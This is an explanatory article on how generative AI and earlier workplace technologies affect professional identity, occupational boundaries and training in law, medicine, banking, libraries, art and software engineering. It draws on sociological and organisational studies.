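# Social risks of generative AI in organisations: professional identity, occupational boundaries and the limits of technical risk frameworks

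## What are professional identity and occupational boundaries, and when is a change in them a risk?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request. It includes chat assistants and agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Before an organisation gives such software to its staff, it mostly checks whether the software leaks data, makes errors or treats some groups worse than others. But people also get much of their sense of who they are from their work, and beginners learn there from senior colleagues. Occupations have customs, and sometimes laws, about which tasks belong to whom. *Social risk* is the chance that deploying a system harms people's roles, relations, learning or standing at work, even if the system performs as intended.

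In an invented but ordinary case, a second-year lawyer at a commercial firm used to write the first draft of most of the advice her team sent out. A senior colleague corrected her drafts heavily at first, then less as the months passed. Then the firm bought an AI assistant. The senior colleague now types in the client's question, gets a decent draft within minutes and forwards it to the junior lawyer, who checks the citations. The firm's security and accuracy reviews found nothing wrong with the assistant, and clients get their advice sooner.

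This office illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The junior's *professional identity* is how she defines herself through the skills, values, tasks and standing of her occupation. If she takes the new arrangement as a sign that the firm no longer needs the kind of lawyer she was becoming, she experiences an *identity threat*. When she tells friends that real lawyering was always about judgement and never about drafting, she is doing *identity work*, the effort people put into forming, repairing, defending or revising an identity. Lawyers as a group hold a *jurisdiction*, a recognised claim to a set of problems and tasks. An *occupational boundary* separates their work from that of paralegals, and a less formal one separates juniors from seniors. The assistant blurs both boundaries, since a paralegal can ask it for a draft as easily as a lawyer can. If the junior lawyers then press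 for a rule that only a qualified lawyer may ask it for drafts, they are doing *boundary work*, which means drawing, defending, moving or opening a boundary.

The technology in the case is already in everyday use. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* that generative AI can produce the kind of documents, including analysis, that a professional would normally write for a client. They suggest that its early uses most directly affect the typical tasks of junior staff.

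The best recent figures on how many people work this way come from the United States. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, draws on four waves of a nationally representative survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which they regularly did and which of those generative AI had helped with. Use was highest in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing, and in tasks such as data analysis, interpretation and writing. It was lowest in personal services and manual work. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because, within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use the technology at all.

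Two lawyers in the same office may do the same job in quite different ways, so a claim about what AI does to "lawyers" will usually be true of only some of them. The popular exposure scores, which use the content of a job to predict how far AI will affect it, are also an incomplete guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that these scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Occupations with more use than the scores predict tend to be ones where workers have a lot of autonomy.

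### How doing the work makes a professional

Yang (2026), in *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, describes professional identity as a self-concept that people draw from their occupation, made up of expertise, status, a sense of purpose and belonging to a group. People build it by performing the tasks of the role and through the reactions of others whose judgement counts. For the junior lawyer, receiving fewer corrections over time was one such reaction.

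The classic study of the process, by Pratt, Rockmann and Kaufmann (2006), followed medical residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) over six years. It found that residents began to rework their identities when they noticed a mismatch between what they did all day and who they thought they were. This mismatch is called a "work-identity integrity violation". A resident might think of herself as a surgeon but spend the week on paperwork. *Socialization, Multiple Identities, and Identity Customization*, by the same three researchers, compared first-year residents in surgery, primary care and radiology, and reported that all of them adjusted their professional identities in some way.

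The adjustments took three forms. Some residents *enriched* their professional identity, keeping it but understanding more deeply what it involved. Others *patched* it, using a second identity to fill the gaps in the first. Others *splinted* it, relying on an older identity, such as that of a student, until the new one was strong enough. The junior lawyer might likewise come to see checking and judging as the deeper part of legal work, think of herself as half lawyer and half project manager, or go on feeling like a trainee for longer than she expected.

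Pratt and colleagues studied one profession, using qualitative methods, long before generative AI, so their work describes a mechanism but offers little evidence of how often each adjustment occurs elsewhere. In their account, the residents' identity learning and their learning of the work reinforced each other. A resident with too much paperwork still performed surgery eventually. The mechanism suggests that a junior lawyer whose drafts come from an AI assistant, by contrast, may not get the experience she needs to develop her professional identity. Faulconbridge and colleagues raise the same worry about professions in general, since most of them train by apprenticeship and tie identity to the mastery of key tasks. They propose a research agenda rather than measure the effect, and they note that published studies lag behind the technology.

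### Identity threat and what people do about it

The standard definition comes from Petriglieri (2011), whose review *Under Threat* recast identity threat as an experience that a person appraises as indicating "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". George (2025), in *From stress to success*, explains the three kinds of harm more plainly. Value is under threat when people feel that others respect the identity less. Meanings are under threat when their understanding of what the identity consists of no longer holds up, and enactment is under threat when they expect to lose the activities through which they express it. The junior lawyer might feel all of these threats or only one. She could lose the drafting (enactment) but keep her colleagues' respect (value).

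Under this definition, whether an event is a threat depends on how a person appraises it. George says that new technology may leave one employee feeling threatened and another not. Her co-author Heather Vough says much the same in George Mason University's *What happens when you can't be yourself at work* (2023), and warns managers that periods of organisational change tend to set off waves of identity threat. A firm therefore can't work out from an assistant's features which of its lawyers will feel threatened, and would have to ask them.

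Petriglieri divides the responses into two groups. The first protects the existing identity by dealing with the source of the threat. A person can disparage whoever or whatever poses it ("the assistant writes like a first-year student"), hide the identity, or try to convince others of its distinctive worth. The second group changes the identity itself. The lawyer might change what being a lawyer means to her, make it matter less in her life, or leave the profession. Both groups are kinds of identity work. *Professional, scholar, or knowledge worker?*, a study of Chinese management researchers, uses Sveningsson and Alvesson's (2003) definition of the term, which covers everything people do to form, maintain and revise their identities so that they keep a sense of being coherent and distinct. People do this even when nothing threatens their identity, but a threat makes more of it necessary.

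The evidence for this scheme is decent but mostly qualitative. Holmes, Whitman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the social identity threat response framework*, collected written accounts from 224 people and analysed 84 of them closely. They found initial support for the theory and three responses it had left out: taking constructive action, ignoring the threat and seeking help. Felix, Tiussi and colleagues (2023), in *The great pretenders?*, interviewed 71 people in Brazil who had chosen to work remotely and faced suspicion for it. Some protected the identity, some restructured it, and others did both at once. Everyone in that sample had said beforehand that remote work was part of who they were, so the study can show the range of responses but not how common identity threat is among workers in general.

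### Jurisdiction: who may do which work

An individual's professional identity is supported by tasks that belong, loosely, to a group. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, define an occupation as a community of practitioners who have similar skills and do common, fairly enduring tasks. A profession is an occupation that has persuaded others, above all the state and the public, to grant it special status and its benefits.

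The most influential account of how groups win and lose such status is *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Earlier research mostly studied one profession at a time, but Abbott treated professions as a system in which each one's position depends on its neighbours. He started from the work itself, which he divided into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the professional assigns a client's problem to a category the profession recognises, as when a lawyer classes a quarrel with a supplier as a breach of contract. Treatment is the action that goes with the category, such as sending a letter demanding payment. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection isn't obvious, as when the contract is ambiguous and suing would lose the client a customer.

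On this view, writing a first draft involves expert judgement, because whoever writes the advice has to decide what kind of problem the client has, what to do about it and why. When the firm gives drafting to an assistant, the assistant makes a first attempt at all three decisions, and the lawyers keep the right to correct it. Whether the lawyers keep the expert part of the work depends on how thoroughly they correct the draft.

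Jurisdiction is a group's claim that it alone should do a particular kind of work. Other groups can contest that claim, and a change in technology often gives them the opportunity. *The system of professions*, a review from the information professions of Abbott's book of the same title, describes how such contests end. One group may take work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the two may coexist, as lawyers and accountants do. Work can also move down within a profession. Library cataloguing was once an esoteric skill, but it passed to clerical staff after librarians codified it. The review also acknowledges that the theory has too many interacting parts to be used for forecasting. It can help identify where a contest is likely, but not which group will win.

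The people around an AI assistant may claim a jurisdiction, even though the assistant itself doesn't. Faulconbridge and colleagues point out that because anyone can instruct these systems in ordinary language, members of other occupations and laypeople can use them for professional purposes, including legal advice. In the junior's firm, the possible claimants would be paralegals, the technology staff who configure the assistant, and clients who try it themselves before asking the firm.

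Such shifts are easy to miss in usage data. An occupation understands a task as an activity done for a purpose, but usage data can omit the purpose. Bick and colleagues point out that researchers who classified ChatGPT conversations put more than 15% of them under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that item. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as drafting a legal document or writing up research, so a log that records only "editing" does not show which occupation's work it was.

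### When a change is a harm

A risk is a chance of harm, so deciding whether a change is a risk requires a standard for harm. A reasonable standard is that someone ends up worse off in role, relations, learning or standing than they would have been without the deployment, that the loss outlasts the adjustment period, and that no gain makes up for it. Unease alone doesn't meet this standard. Felix and colleagues note that the instability caused by an identity threat is typically temporary, because people find ways of coping, and George adds that some people come to see the threat as a chance to grow and end up with an identity they value more.

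People can feel threatened by a change that does them little harm, and the reverse also happens. A lawyer who hates the AI assistant for six months and then discovers that she prefers advising clients to drafting has felt threatened but lost little. Another lawyer may be delighted with it from the first day, then find in her sixth year that she can't tell a sound draft from a plausible one. She is probably the worse off of the two, but a survey of staff morale would miss her because she never felt threatened.

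The loss may extend beyond the person who uses the system. If juniors don't learn to draft, the firm may save money at first but lack competent reviewers some years later. The client depends on those reviewers and can't judge their competence. The occupation has a collective problem, since each firm can save money by training fewer people and hiring trained seniors from its competitors, but this stops working once every firm does it. These losses are possibilities to investigate, and there are gains to weigh against them. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite experiments in which generative AI greatly narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers on writing tasks. A junior who produces good work in her first year has gained something, even if it is unclear how much of the skill is hers.

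Some boundaries may also deserve to move. A paralegal who can competently handle simple contracts with an AI assistant's help has a better job than before, and the client has a smaller bill. To them, lawyers' concern for their identity can look like concern for their privileges. This suspicion has a long tradition in sociology. In what Muzio and colleagues call the power lens, professions are self-interested groups that use knowledge to obtain a monopoly over expert work. *Boundary work and social closure*, a textbook chapter, cites the sociologist Eliot Freidson's account of how medicine won its autonomy by gaining the support of political and economic elites. Even practices that look like quality control can be interpreted this way. Large law firms promote some juniors each year and push out the rest, which a defender would call selecting the best and a critic would call a way for partners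 to extract longer hours.

The case for the professions is stronger than critics sometimes admit. Entry barriers can keep out incompetent practitioners and guarantee a standard of training that clients can't check for themselves. Vogd adds that if anyone could practise, only the market would govern the work, and competition could easily corrupt it. He notes that Freidson, a leading critic of medical dominance in 1970, had come to see something productive in professional control by 2001.

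Professionals who hesitate over AI are also not necessarily guarding their status. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, a study of psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service, found that people who felt more threatened intended to use generative AI less. But after accounting for how useful and easy they found it and what their colleagues thought, adding identity threat raised the share of variation in intentions explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. The study covered one profession and measured intentions, not behaviour, but it gives little support to the idea that identity is the main barrier.

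Whether a boundary is worth keeping doesn't depend on the motive behind it. Junior lawyers who insist on continuing to write first drafts may well be protecting their own standing, but clients still benefit if drafting teaches those lawyers to catch errors that would otherwise harm clients. If the rule would only preserve billable hours, clients gain nothing from it, and the juniors' discomfort is a reason to help them through the change but a poor reason to stop it.

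## What did earlier workplace technologies do to professions?

The law firm in the hypothetical case has to decide who drafts and who checks without knowing how it will turn out. Hospitals, libraries, banks and accounting firms have faced similar decisions about earlier machines, and researchers studied some of these cases closely. They show how roles change when a machine takes over part of the work, and how badly people can misjudge the change at the start. They can't be used to predict what generative AI will do to a profession, because none of those machines could write a client letter.

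### One scanner, two hospitals

Barley (1986), in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, studied the arrival of CT scanners at two Massachusetts hospitals. He shadowed radiologists, who interpret the scans, and technologists, who operate the machines, from before the scanners came into use until almost nine months afterwards. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, retell his study phase by phase and add their own explanation.

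The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred two technologists who didn't from elsewhere in radiology. The radiologist told the technologists what he wanted and often why, they explained their choices to him, and by the end of the third week they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists knew more about the machine than these doctors, who outranked them. They taught the doctors discreetly, and some doctors asked them what a scan showed, although interpreting scans was supposed to be the doctors' expertise. Doctors also blamed technologists for faults in the equipment. The radiologists became anxious and hostile, then withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine scanning decisions alone.

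At Urban, the other hospital, the radiologists were the ones who knew about CT. The hospital recruited an experienced radiologist, paired him with one of its own who had kept up with the literature, and staffed the scanner with eight technologists trained in other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders, usually without reasons, contradicted their own earlier orders and took over the controls. The technologists decided that the orders were arbitrary and kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took these questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn.

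After four weeks, the doctors at Urban stayed out of the scanning area to encourage the technologists to work independently. But the technologists had never learned the reasons behind the orders, so they went to the doctors' office to ask and met with derision. Two weeks later the doctors came back and took charge again. Relations improved only after the hospital transferred the four technologists whom the doctors thought least competent and radiologists new to CT began rotating in. These radiologists asked the technologists for help, and the two groups started running scans together.

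The arrival of inexperienced doctors therefore ended cooperation at Suburban and began it at Urban. Black and colleagues attribute the difference to the relative skill of doctors and technologists in operating the scanner. People learn the scanner by operating it, and those who know it best tend to operate it, so an early gap in knowledge can widen. In their computer model of the two hospitals, the scanner's benefits were likely to come fastest when doctors and technologists were similarly skilled at operating it. Suburban's technologists were far ahead of the incoming doctors. Urban's technologists had only recently learned CT, so the gap there was probably smaller.

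Barley's study is famous for showing that the same technology can produce different organisations, but part of its evidence is disputed. Besides observing people, Barley measured the share of operating decisions that doctors made over time and fitted straight lines to the results. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed those data. Because a straight line can predict impossible shares, below zero or above one, Hunter transformed the figures and then fitted a curve. He also used fewer variables to mark off the phases. On this analysis, the two departments did not hand decisions to technologists at different rates or pass through different numbers of phases.

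Hunter's result doesn't contradict Barley's observations of how people treated each other. It is also compatible with Urban's doctors keeping more of the decisions throughout, since two departments can change at the same rate from different starting points. Two hospitals can't show how large the effect of staffing is, but they support the more modest claim that who knows the machine best when it arrives can affect who ends up in charge of it.

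### Why librarians underrated internet search

The hospitals chose to buy their scanners, but librarians had no such choice about internet search because their patrons could use it without them. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do-All Over Again*, studied how American librarians adjusted to it. They analysed 199 articles about the internet, written by and for librarians over 22 years, and looked for changes in how librarians defined themselves through their work.

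At first the librarians described internet search as a niche that wouldn't spread, and stressed that their own service was better. Later they conceded the simple questions to search engines and kept the interpretation of harder ones for themselves. They then tried to influence the technology by teaching people to use search tools and offering their expertise to the companies that built them, but the companies preferred to work on their own. Eventually librarians worked on scholarly search engines and on tools tied to library collections. By then they described a librarian as someone who connected patrons with useful material and helped them interpret it, rather than as the person who knew the best answer.

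The early dismissal is surprising because many librarians had the technical knowledge to see what was coming. Irwin, a former librarian, points out in the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013) that many were already building searchable online databases of their collections, much like what the search engines aimed to develop. She and Nelson call this the "paradox of expertise". Librarians probably dismissed search engines because they judged them by the standards of a good librarian, who finds the best source and knows why it is the best. Early search engines did not meet that standard, but many patrons only wanted a quick answer that was good enough.

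An expert's first opinion of a new tool can therefore be a poor guide to how it will affect their own job. The partners in the invented case could misjudge their AI assistant in the same way.

The evidence also does not fully support the happy ending in the librarians' story. Articles in professional journals show what a profession's writers argued in public, which may differ from what most librarians thought, and people who leave a profession usually stop writing for its journals. A new identity also does not mean that as many jobs survived or that they paid as well. The university's account mentions lift operators, bowling-pin setters and lamplighters, whose occupations disappeared without taking on a new role.

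### Loan consultants who lost the decision

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) describes bank employees who had much less room to use new software for their own purposes than librarians had with search engines. A large German banking group had long used software that recommended loan decisions, which its consultants were free to ignore. In 2017 the supplier launched a version, called CleverLoan in the paper, that made the decision itself for private loans of up to $100,000. A consultant enters the customer's details, and within minutes the screen shows an approval or a rejection, the terms, and a guideline for explaining them. The consultant can't change the result, and nobody at the bank knows exactly how the software reaches it, because the supplier keeps the method secret.

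The bank made the change because online competitors were faster, too many borrowers defaulted, and it had too few loan consultants and too many front-desk staff. CleverLoan succeeded on these measures. Customers got immediate answers, defaults fell and the small-loan business became more profitable.

Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants, 14 managers and 11 people at the supplier during 2019. All the consultants had the same job description and tasks, but they saw the job very differently depending on whether they had done it before CleverLoan. Experienced consultants had previously approved loans on their own judgement, and one compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor. Another said, "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant." In Petriglieri's terms, they had lost the activity that expressed their identity and some of the respect that came with it.

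Their newer colleagues had come from the front desk or from outside the bank, with little or no experience of lending. CleverLoan let them do work they would not have qualified for before. They thought of themselves as real consultants, whose job was to guide the customer through the process.

The experienced consultants tried to recover what they had lost. They used the software's alerts, such as a notice that a customer had applied to another bank, to offer advice before the customer asked for it. They steered conversations from the loan towards savings and pensions, where the software mattered less. They also insisted that they could handle difficult cases that the newcomers could not.

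Some consultants falsified data. One explained that changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval, because the software didn't necessarily check that entry. The motive was partly sympathy for the customer and partly, "perhaps even subconsciously", to regain some of the consultant's old capability.

The newcomers relied on the features that their colleagues resented. If a customer objected to a rejection, the newcomers showed the customer the screen, which ended the discussion. They took their explanations from the guideline and asked the supplier questions by live chat, which hid the gaps in their knowledge from colleagues.

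This case shows how a social risk can turn into a technical one. A review of CleverLoan's performance would have found faster decisions and fewer defaults, but taking away the consultants' discretion had also given some of them a reason to corrupt the data. The supplier noticed and installed software to detect suspicious patterns. According to its former chief executive, the supplier usually ignored a single offender but acted on clusters within a branch, and the bank was liable for the losses. Strich and colleagues also warn that staff who have never assessed a loan themselves may not notice the system's mistakes.

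People with more power can resist a new system more strongly. The LSE describes a law firm where two groups of experts sabotaged a knowledge management system (software for storing and sharing what a firm knows) because it threatened their professional identities. The system fell into disuse. Strich and colleagues cite a related study by Nach (2015), in which doctors and nurses adapted their identities to a new electronic records system according to how much control they had over it. Workers who don't resist a system may therefore have accepted it, or they may have no way to resist.

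By the standard of harm set out earlier, the bank's experienced consultants can reasonably claim that they were harmed. They lost discretion and standing, and the better cross-selling tools did little to make up for it. The newcomers gained a better job from the same deployment. The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they cannot show how long either effect lasted. The experienced consultants were also describing their old job after losing the best part of it, and may have remembered it too fondly. German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks, so the losses could be larger in a country without such protection.

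### How lawyers and accountants gave up the routine work

Lawyers and accountants usually have more influence over their tools than the loan consultants did. Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2023), in *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence*, studied mid-sized law and accounting firms in England between 2018 and 2020. They read 876 articles and reports and held 34 exploratory interviews, followed by 51 more in firms that were introducing AI. The tools were specialised, and two of them did work that had mostly belonged to juniors: Kira searched contracts for clauses that might cause trouble, and InFlo checked a company's transactions for signs of a problem.

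The professionals let this work go with little resistance because they redefined their profession. They now called document review "administration" and said their real work was judgement, meaning ambiguous decisions and advice tailored to a particular client. Faulconbridge and colleagues describe this as *adjusting* one claim, by giving up the routine work, while *restating* another, by insisting that judgement needs a qualified human. The junior lawyer who tells her friends that real lawyering was never about drafting makes the same argument for herself.

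The firms also brought in technologists, some without legal or accounting training, to configure and run the software. These technologists needed a recognised role of their own and a way of working with the professionals. It was also unclear how they could be promoted, since these firms are partnerships and partners have traditionally been qualified lawyers or accountants.

Faulconbridge and colleagues call this pattern *intertwined boundary work*, meaning that a change to one boundary leads to changes in others. Sometimes the first change creates an opportunity. Lawyers who no longer read every contract, for instance, have time to develop new services with the technologists. The first change can also make others necessary, because the same lawyers now depend on the technologists and have to agree with them on who does what. The researchers conclude that AI was reorganising the professions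 and reject the prediction that it would end them.

That conclusion may partly reflect the choice of interviewees. The researchers picked firms known for being relatively advanced in AI, and for the exploratory interviews they spoke to partners, technologists and people in charge of technology or innovation, who had good reasons to present the change as progress. Document review was a chore to partners, but juniors might have said that losing it took away a way to learn what contracts look like. Juniors did keep one useful task, the first interpretation of what the software found.

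### A patent firm without a settled identity

The lawyers and accountants agreed on what they were defending. Ahuja, Pemer and Mastio (2026), in *AI and identity work*, interviewed 42 patent attorneys and specialist staff at a patent law firm that was introducing a new AI tool, and found less agreement. Patent attorneys need both technical and legal knowledge because they describe inventions in legal terms and establish how the inventions differ from what already exists.

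The attorneys responded in three ways: *contesting* the tool's effect on perceptions of their autonomy, *compromising* by trying to fit it into the firm's existing procedures, and *connecting* by finding new ways to work with clients. They moved between these responses without forming a new shared idea of what a patent attorney is. Ahuja and colleagues call the result a fragmented professional identity, and contrast it with earlier research in which professionals revised their identity to include the technology.

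Although the study appeared in September 2026, it is probably not evidence about generative AI. Ahuja and colleagues' abstract does not give the tool's name or the interview dates, but two of the three researchers had described what looks like the same project seven years earlier. In *‘What a feeling!’ AI and identity challenges of Patent Attorneys in Australia*, Mastio and Ahuja (2019) reported on an Australian firm that was developing an AI tool to help attorneys describe inventions and find the closest existing patents. They collected their data between November 2017 and March 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

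The match isn't certain. The 2019 abstract is based on four focus groups with six attorneys and on three interviews, so most of the 42 interviews must come from another time or another firm. Until the dates are clear, the findings are best treated as evidence about AI before generative models.

The earlier work on the Australian firm also shows in more detail how attorneys defended their expertise. When asked to test the tool, they said that drafting a patent depended on "feelings", meaning a kind of intuition. *Identities and Technology* (2020), a conference abstract from the same research, interprets this talk as identity work that helped attorneys feel relevant and cope with the disruption. That may be true even if the attorneys were right about how they drafted. Experts do rely on intuition, but appealing to it is also convenient because people outside the profession cannot easily check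 the claim.

It is unclear whether the fragmentation among the patent attorneys lasted, because Ahuja and colleagues studied the period when the firm first introduced the tool. The librarians took many years to redefine their job, and interviews midway through would probably have found some who dismissed search engines working beside others who taught people to use them. A follow-up study of the patent firm would be needed to find out whether its attorneys eventually settled on a common response.

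### What carries over to generative AI

Most of the processes in these cases should also occur with generative AI, because they depend on how people divide work and earn respect. A new tool can raise the standing of some workers and lower that of others in the same job. People who lose a task tend to redefine their profession around the tasks they keep. The trouble at Suburban could easily recur in an office where juniors use an AI assistant better than the partners who supervise them.

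Generative AI can be used for a much wider range of tasks than these earlier tools. A CT scanner makes images, and CleverLoan decided on small loans. Each tool left other work untouched, so the people it displaced could move to that work. Loan consultants turned to pensions and savings, and lawyers to judgement and client advice. Generative AI can make a passable attempt at many of these tasks too, so a profession that gives up one task may soon face the same problem with the next. Breadth can also help professionals. The librarians recovered partly by finding their own uses for search engines, and a general-purpose assistant offers far more room for that than a loan system with fixed fields.

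Generative AI also differs in what it produces. Kira found clauses and a search engine found pages, which a professional still had to turn into advice, but generative AI can write the advice itself. The accountants and lawyers of 2018 to 2020 defended their position by saying software couldn't do the nuanced part of the job. A client who sees a fluent draft may stop believing them, whether or not the draft is sound. Fluent output also makes it less clear who is responsible. The bank's newcomers could point to a rejection on the screen as the system's decision, but a junior lawyer who sends out a generated letter presents it as her own work.

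Strich and colleagues caution that people may react differently to systems they can overrule, and most users of generative AI can edit or discard what it produces. The study's findings therefore apply most directly to firms that remove this freedom. At the bank they studied, the software gave advice for years before the supplier made the software's decisions binding. A firm could do the same with an AI agent that first proposes actions and later carries them out.

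Adoption of generative AI is also less orderly. The hospitals, the bank and the professional firms all decided to introduce their systems, whereas a lawyer can open a chat assistant on her phone without asking anyone. The closest precedent is internet search, which library patrons adopted without waiting for librarians to approve. With generative AI, the professionals themselves can do the same, often alongside an official programme. Haubrich, Pemer and Haefliger (2026), in *The rise of the unanchored worker*, observe that professional firms have adopted generative AI remarkably quickly, but that knowledge of how it has changed them remains limited.

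Private use of AI makes it harder to know what the technology has changed. Barley could watch the radiology departments before the scanners started running, so he knew what had changed. If a firm surveys its lawyers just before it officially launches an AI assistant, they may already have been using one for a year. If their habits and their view of the job have shifted in that time, comparing the firm before and after the launch will miss part of the change.

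## How does generative AI change people's sense of their profession?

Few researchers asked people how they saw their profession before generative AI reached it. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. They asked the same questions each year, starting when the available tools were mostly photo filters and avatar generators. Eleven of the painters worked professionally for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists.

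In 2021 many of the painters were curious about AI, and one said it felt like a toy. By 2022 image generators had spread across social media, and many painters dismissed the results as garbage or soulless collage. In 2023 and 2024 several were using the generators for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches. By 2025 some had decided which parts of a picture they would always do themselves, while others no longer knew what their role was.

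These accounts, together with studies of software engineers and lawyers, suggest a rough sequence. AI takes over a task that used to show a person's skill. The person now specifies and checks work instead of making it, and others start to give credit differently. The person then defends the old professional identity, revises it or leaves. People don't always follow this order. Some painters let AI paint their backgrounds in the same year that they refused to call it an author.

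### From making to checking

People often start by handing AI the work they don't mind losing. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. They delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most design decisions for themselves. One said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude for it.

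People who choose which tasks to delegate to AI can protect the ones that matter most to their identity, but they don't always keep that choice. One painter felt cornered in 2022 because colleagues kept posting AI drafts in the group chat. By 2024 he said he had no choice, since AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days. He still believed his own work looked better, "but that doesn't matter". The division of work also shifted at Anthropic as the models improved, with design and planning rising from 1% to 10% of the use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, between February and August 2025.

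Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, use the term *supervisory engineering work* for what engineers take on instead: directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. They see this work as more than extra code review, because engineers also shape the output before and while the AI produces it. One engineer at Anthropic estimated that more than 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code.

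Supervising AI can take a lot of skill. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with AI agents and then interviewed them. The developers kept control of the work instead of "vibe coding", or accepting code without examining it closely. But even skilled supervision may not feel like the old profession. A painter who used AI for backgrounds wouldn't let it draw a character's face, because then "it starts to feel like I'm just approving someone else's work".

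Checking also depends on skills that people learn by making things. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior might propose. Only an experienced person, the engineer said, would have recognised the problem. Some engineers there worry that they will lose this ability if they stop writing code, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". A few sometimes turn down Claude's help to stay in practice.

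Lawyers face the same difficulty with reading and writing. There was little research on lawyers and generative AI, so Bell and Rogers (2025), in *Becoming, Doing, Being*, combined earlier studies of several professions and technologies to work out how it could affect lawyers' identity. One of these studies, by Sinsheimer and Herring (2016), examined how seven lawyers read and wrote at work. The juniors spent most of their time reading for a purpose, and they moved back and forth between reading and writing while thinking through a problem. Even document review seemed to teach them to read quickly and purposefully. The English law firms described earlier had relabelled document review as administration, so they may have lost part of the training for the judgement they wanted to keep.

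### Who gets the credit

Generative AI can make it harder for people to judge what they are good at from others' reactions, even when their work improves. A backend engineer at Anthropic, who specialises in the part of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude's help. When the astonished designers asked whether the engineer had really done it, the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." A painter's name on a picture used to guarantee that it was original, but in 2022 she wondered what her signature meant if people couldn't tell which pictures were original.

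Senior staff can lose the recognition that comes from being asked for help. Anthropic found that its staff now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came by less often, but acknowledged that the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff said their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed.

People have a reason to hide their use of AI if colleagues think less of work done with its help. Bell and Rogers cite an early study in which lawyers and law students preferred documents they believed a human had written. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the social side of learning to use generative AI at work.

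Contradictory messages about AI make it harder for professionals to know what will earn respect. Bell and Rogers describe how some large Australian firms push their lawyers to adopt AI quickly, while the chief justice of New South Wales has linked its use to laziness. Partners in the same firm could therefore disagree about whether a junior lawyer who uses AI is modern or careless.

### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

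Self-determination theory, which dates from the 1980s, offers one explanation of why a tool can please one person and upset another. According to the theory, motivation and well-being depend on three psychological needs: feeling effective at what one does (*competence*), feeling in charge of one's own actions (*autonomy*) and feeling connected to other people (*relatedness*). The theory is about motivation rather than identity, but many people meet these needs largely through their work, so a change that frustrates the needs can also make them doubt who they are professionally.

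Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge, in *GenAI and the psychology of work*, apply the theory to generative AI and argue that it can satisfy or frustrate each need. Puntoni, a marketing professor, gives examples in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Psychological Impact of Gen AI*. Someone who can now do advanced data analysis by asking questions in ordinary language may feel more competent, and more autonomous because they depend less on others. Someone else may doubt the value of their skills, or feel that they no longer control how they work because they have to use the tool. Relatedness suffers if people feel alienated from a company that has introduced AI in a threatening way.

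In *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) used the same three needs to compare junior and senior engineers at SoftCloud, their name for a mid-sized American firm that monitors computer systems for its clients. Thirty-five engineers, half of those invited, answered a survey in May and June 2023. Between June and August, the researchers interviewed six juniors with less than five years of experience and five seniors with more. Eight of these eleven engineers used generative AI.

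The juniors liked the tools' speed but feared for their competence. One said jumping straight to ChatGPT would harm them in the long run, and tried to think problems through alone first. Others played the technology down as "just a tool" that found the same answers as Google, only faster. Most of the seniors felt little threat to their competence because they saw few uses for AI in their own work. One senior, however, said jobs that used to take a week now took three or four days.

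Juniors and seniors both worried about autonomy, which juniors understood as ownership and seniors as responsibility. One junior wanted to take some pride in the code and not have it all "spit out of the machine". Seniors would have to answer for whatever the juniors produced. One senior wanted people to write their own code because a person who understands the code can take responsibility for it and fix it later, not necessarily because human code was better.

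Both senior and junior engineers tended to think that AI threatened somebody else's job. Seniors pointed to customer support and junior positions, and one junior worried about "people who come after me". One senior, defending the need for experienced staff, said that seniors spent 10 to 15% of the year mentoring, so even if AI cut that to 5%, the company would need 20 seniors to save one position.

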